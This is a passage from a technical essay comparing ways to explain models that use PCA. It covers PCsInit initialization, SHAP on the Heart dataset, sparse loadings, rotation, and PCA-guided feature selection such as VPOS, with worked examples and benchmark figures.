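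One variant, PCsInit-Sub, saves time by computing PCA on a random 20% of the training data. The other, PCsInit-Act, adds an activation function that replaces negative outputs of the first layer with 0, so the arbitrary sign of a component matters. If z1 is 1.41, the function outputs 1.41, but if the software had returned the component with the opposite sign, z1 would be -1.41 and the function would output 0.

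### A frozen first layer is a PCA pipeline

Suppose the first layer stays frozen throughout training. With a bias of −Wᵀμ, which is zero for centred data, it outputs Wᵀx − Wᵀμ. If g stands for the later layers, the network computes

g(Wᵀx − Wᵀμ) = g(Wᵀ(x − μ)) = f(x).

This is the same function as PCA followed by a separate network g. Both give the same prediction for every input, including altered ones, so occluding or shuffling an original feature produces identical scores. LIME and SHAP also give identical feature scores if they use the same settings and random draws.

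Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that performance is the same in this case, but argue that the frozen network is easier to explain because SHAP can run directly on its input. SHAP can also run on the pipeline's input if the analyst gives it a function that projects the features before calling g. The frozen network's advantage is convenience, since the analyst doesn't have to store a separate projection matrix and remember to apply it.

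### Training the first layer changes the model

Once the first layer starts to change, the network can recover information that PCA discarded. In the running example, a linear network first learns the pipeline's function, x1 + x2 + x3. The missing term, x1 − x2, is positively correlated with x1 and negatively with x2, so the next training steps raise x1's weight and lower x2's. With small steps and enough time, gradient descent on the squared error reaches the exact rule, 2x1 + x3. The occlusion scores then match those of model h instead of the pipeline's, though each set is correct for the model it describes.

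The recovery can be slow. Under plain gradient descent, the missing term initially shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of the discarded component, so with a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the network would need about twenty times as long. Nguyen and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps, which may reduce the delay.

PCsInit can therefore overcome a limitation of PCA by letting training change the first layer's weights, but the layer's outputs are then no longer principal components and may be correlated.

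Nguyen and colleagues report that PCsInit and its variants matched or outperformed networks trained on components on most of their datasets. The gains were especially clear on two datasets with many features relative to their number of samples, one of which had 1,087 features and 360 samples. Recovered information may explain part of the gains, but PCsInit also has many more weights to adjust.

### The comparison on the Heart dataset

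Nguyen and colleagues compared explanations on the Heart dataset, which has 267 samples, 44 features and two classes. They applied Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to predictions made with different subsets of the inputs. They plotted the ten features with the highest scores for the PCsInit network. In one prediction, feature 28 had the most influence for both classes.

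The plot for the network trained on components showed the ten highest-scoring components instead. A heat map then showed how each component's importance was divided among the features. For one class, features 7, 17, 23, 24 and 34 stood out in the second component's column, but a reader would have to combine all ten columns to judge a feature's overall importance.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that PCsInit gives "more direct, transparent, and stable explanations". The plots show that a list of features is easier to read than a list of components with a heat map. However, the comparison changes both the model and the inputs being scored. Kernel SHAP could also have scored the 44 features of the PCA pipeline, so that both plots listed features.

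The comparison also does not measure faithfulness, because Nguyen and colleagues do not remove the highest-scoring features to see whether the predictions change accordingly. They do not measure how well explanations agree between training runs, which a claim of stability would require. A network with its first layer frozen throughout would be a useful control. If Kernel SHAP scored the features of both networks, any systematic difference would come from the extra training, not from how the explanation was presented.

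PCsInit also takes longer to train. On the Heart dataset, its cumulative running time eventually overtook that of the network trained on components, because PCsInit processes all the original features in every epoch. PCsInit-Sub shortens only the initial PCA. An implementation could save time in the first 30 epochs by storing the frozen layer's outputs, but not in the remaining 170. Nguyen and colleagues add that the method may not suit convolutional networks, because PCA can lose spatial information. PCsInit cannot be used with a random forest, which has no first layer to initialize.

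### What the alternatives change

Other design choices work with any kind of model. The table shows what a linear model learns under each when the target is 2x1 + x3 and the model receives two inputs, with PCsInit for comparison:

| Choice | What changes | Learned function | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the existing pipeline by features | Only the explanation | x1 + x2 + x3 | 0.4 |
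| PCsInit, fully trained | The projection, during training | 2x1 + x3 | 0 |
| Sparse loadings, at most two features each | The components | x1 + x2 + x3 | 0.4 |
| Separate PCA for {x1, x2} and {x3} | The components | x1 + x2 + x3 | 0.4 |
| Rotation of the retained components | The components | x1 + x2 + x3 | 0.4 |
| Selection of two features | The model's inputs | 2x1 + x3 or 1.6x2 + x3 | 0 or 1.44 |

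Sparse loadings, grouping and rotation can make components easier to name, but here they do not help the model distinguish x1 from x2. Only PCsInit and feature selection can, and feature selection does so only if it keeps x1.

### Running the explainer on the existing pipeline

Explaining the existing pipeline requires no retraining and cannot reduce accuracy, but it takes more computing time than explaining the components.

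Software can handle much of the conversion. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python system that separately tracks the data formats that the model needs, the explanation algorithm perturbs and people read. The system can convert some scores exactly, for example by adding the contributions of the yes-or-no columns that represent one categorical feature. Zytek and colleagues warn that it may not be possible to convert contribution scores this way when a step aggregates features. With PCA, the analyst can avoid the problem by having the algorithm perturb the data before the projection.

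Zytek and colleagues also tested whether readable features help people. They showed 94 participants SHAP explanations of predicted house prices and student results, using either the model's encoded and normalized features or ordinary ones. Among participants without real-estate experience, those with little data expertise rated the ordinary features as more useful (3.06 versus 2.40 out of 5), while those with more data expertise preferred the encoded features (3.01 versus 2.73). The study did not include PCA, but it suggests the benefit of translating an explanation depends on who reads it.

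### Sparse loadings

Sparse PCA limits how many features each component can use, so occluding a component changes only a short list of features. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2026), in *msPCA*, measured how much variance this costs on four datasets:

| Data | Features | Sparse components | Variance, sparse | Variance, ordinary PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 11 | 3, with 4 features each | 82.9% | 89.9% |
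| Timber | 13 | 6, with 4 features each | 78.6% | 87.7% |
| Breast tumour genes | 500 | 3, with 20 features each | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Bacterial genes | 4,088 | 2, with 20 features each | 0.8% | 47.8% |

The measure exaggerates the loss in the last two rows. A component with 20 standardized features can have a variance of at most 20, so two such components can have at most 1% of the total variance of 4,088 genes. But they may still predict many of the genes they leave out. In the running example, a component consisting of x1 alone has 33% of the total variance, compared with 60% for z1. But x1 also predicts 64% of the variance of x2, so it can account for 55% of the total variance when that prediction is included.

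Variance is only a rough guide to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues lost accuracy with sparse PCA even though they tuned the sparsity and the classifier together.

Ordinary PCA produces uncorrelated components with orthogonal loadings, but sparse components generally cannot have both properties. If the loadings are orthogonal, the components may be correlated, and shuffling one at a time can create unusual combinations of values. If the components are uncorrelated instead, μ + Wz is no longer the right reconstruction, because projecting it again would not return the same z. Occluding an original feature works in both cases, since it needs only the rule for computing the components.

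The choice between orthogonal loadings and uncorrelated components can change what the components appear to mean. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet computed four components of ten stocks each from the daily returns of 423 US companies, after removing market-wide movement. With orthogonal loadings, three components consisted of utilities and one of real-estate trusts. With uncorrelated components, one covered utilities, and the others were led by housebuilders, health insurers and oil companies. Requiring uncorrelated components also substantially reduced the variance explained.

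Some data produce sparse components without any constraint. If groups of features are uncorrelated, as {x1, x2} and x3 are, ordinary PCA can keep each component within one group without losing anything. *Beyond Regularization* (2025) builds on this by looking for components that follow the zeros in the covariance matrix. This is attractive when such groups exist, but real correlations are seldom exactly zero.

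### Grouping and rotation

An analyst who already knows which features belong together can apply PCA to each group separately, as the rock glacier study did with its texture features. Each component then involves only one kind of measurement. However, components from different groups can be correlated, and they cannot retain more variance than the same number of components from ordinary PCA.

*Benchmarking feature projection methods in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2025) suggests that a model for medical scans could keep features that doctors understand, such as a tumour's volume, and combine only the abstract texture measurements. It leaves testing this to future studies.

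Rotating the components doesn't require defining groups in advance. Varimax, which Chang and Chen also tested, rotates components to give each one a few large loadings, and it can undo an accidental rotation. For example, if two components with similar variances come out as 45° mixtures of z1 and z2, varimax recovers z1 and z2 from the loadings alone.

Rotating the components without rescaling them keeps the loadings at right angles but can make the components correlated. For example, rotating z1 and z2, with variances of 1.8 and 1, by 45° produces two components with a correlation of 0.29. Dividing the components by their standard deviations before rotating keeps them uncorrelated, but the loadings are no longer at right angles.

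Rotating the components does not change the feature scores of a linear model refitted by least squares. It can change the scores of a decision tree, because a tree splits on one component at a time and rotation changes which splits are available.

### Selecting features instead of mixing them

Feature selection removes the need for translation, because every model input is a measured quantity. It can still use PCA to choose the features. In *Variance-Preserving Orthogonal Selection (VPOS)*, Koseoglu and Yanikoglu (2026) multiply each feature's loadings by the components' standard deviations, which gives a vector for each feature, and select the feature with the longest vector. They then subtract from every other feature's vector its projection onto the selected one, and repeat.

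With the two retained components of the running example, the method selects x3 first. Features x1 and x2 then tie, and selecting either reduces the other's remaining length to zero. The method does not use the target, so its selection criterion does not favor x1 over x2.

A set of features that represents the others well can still predict badly. Koseoglu and Yanikoglu chose 20 of 2,000 genes in a colon cancer dataset and tested how well they reconstructed other genes and identified tumours. A simpler ranking by loadings, without the subtraction step, had a higher reconstruction error than the ranking with it (0.89 compared with 0.83) but classified more samples correctly (85% compared with 68%). With only 62 samples, both accuracies are uncertain.

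Demircioğlu directly compared selecting features with mixing them on 50 datasets of features computed from medical scans. Each method reduced the data to between 1 and 32 inputs for a classifier. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On average, PCA ranked below every selection method, and it was the best method on only one dataset.

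The result was less clear when Demircioğlu compared the best selection method with the best mixing method on each dataset. The average difference was negligible, but selection was better by more than 0.10 on one dataset and mixing by about 0.06 on another. The number of features, the number of patients and the balance of classes did not predict which would do better. Demircioğlu identified the best methods after seeing the results, so an analyst cannot use this comparison to choose a method in advance.

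Unlike PCA, the selection methods could use the target. Demircioğlu doubts that this explains their advantage, because the classifiers also learn from the target. But as the running example shows, a classifier cannot recover information that PCA has discarded, so the difference may matter a lot when only a few inputs remain.

Selection also has a practical advantage, because a hospital needs to compute only the selected features for new patients, while a component may require all of them. However, a discarded feature always gets a score of 0, even if it is medically important. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* gives the example of glucose and insulin, which are correlated in people without diabetes. A selection method might keep one and drop the other as redundant, although a doctor would interpret them differently. The paper therefore recommends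 using clinical knowledge as well as statistics to decide which features to keep.
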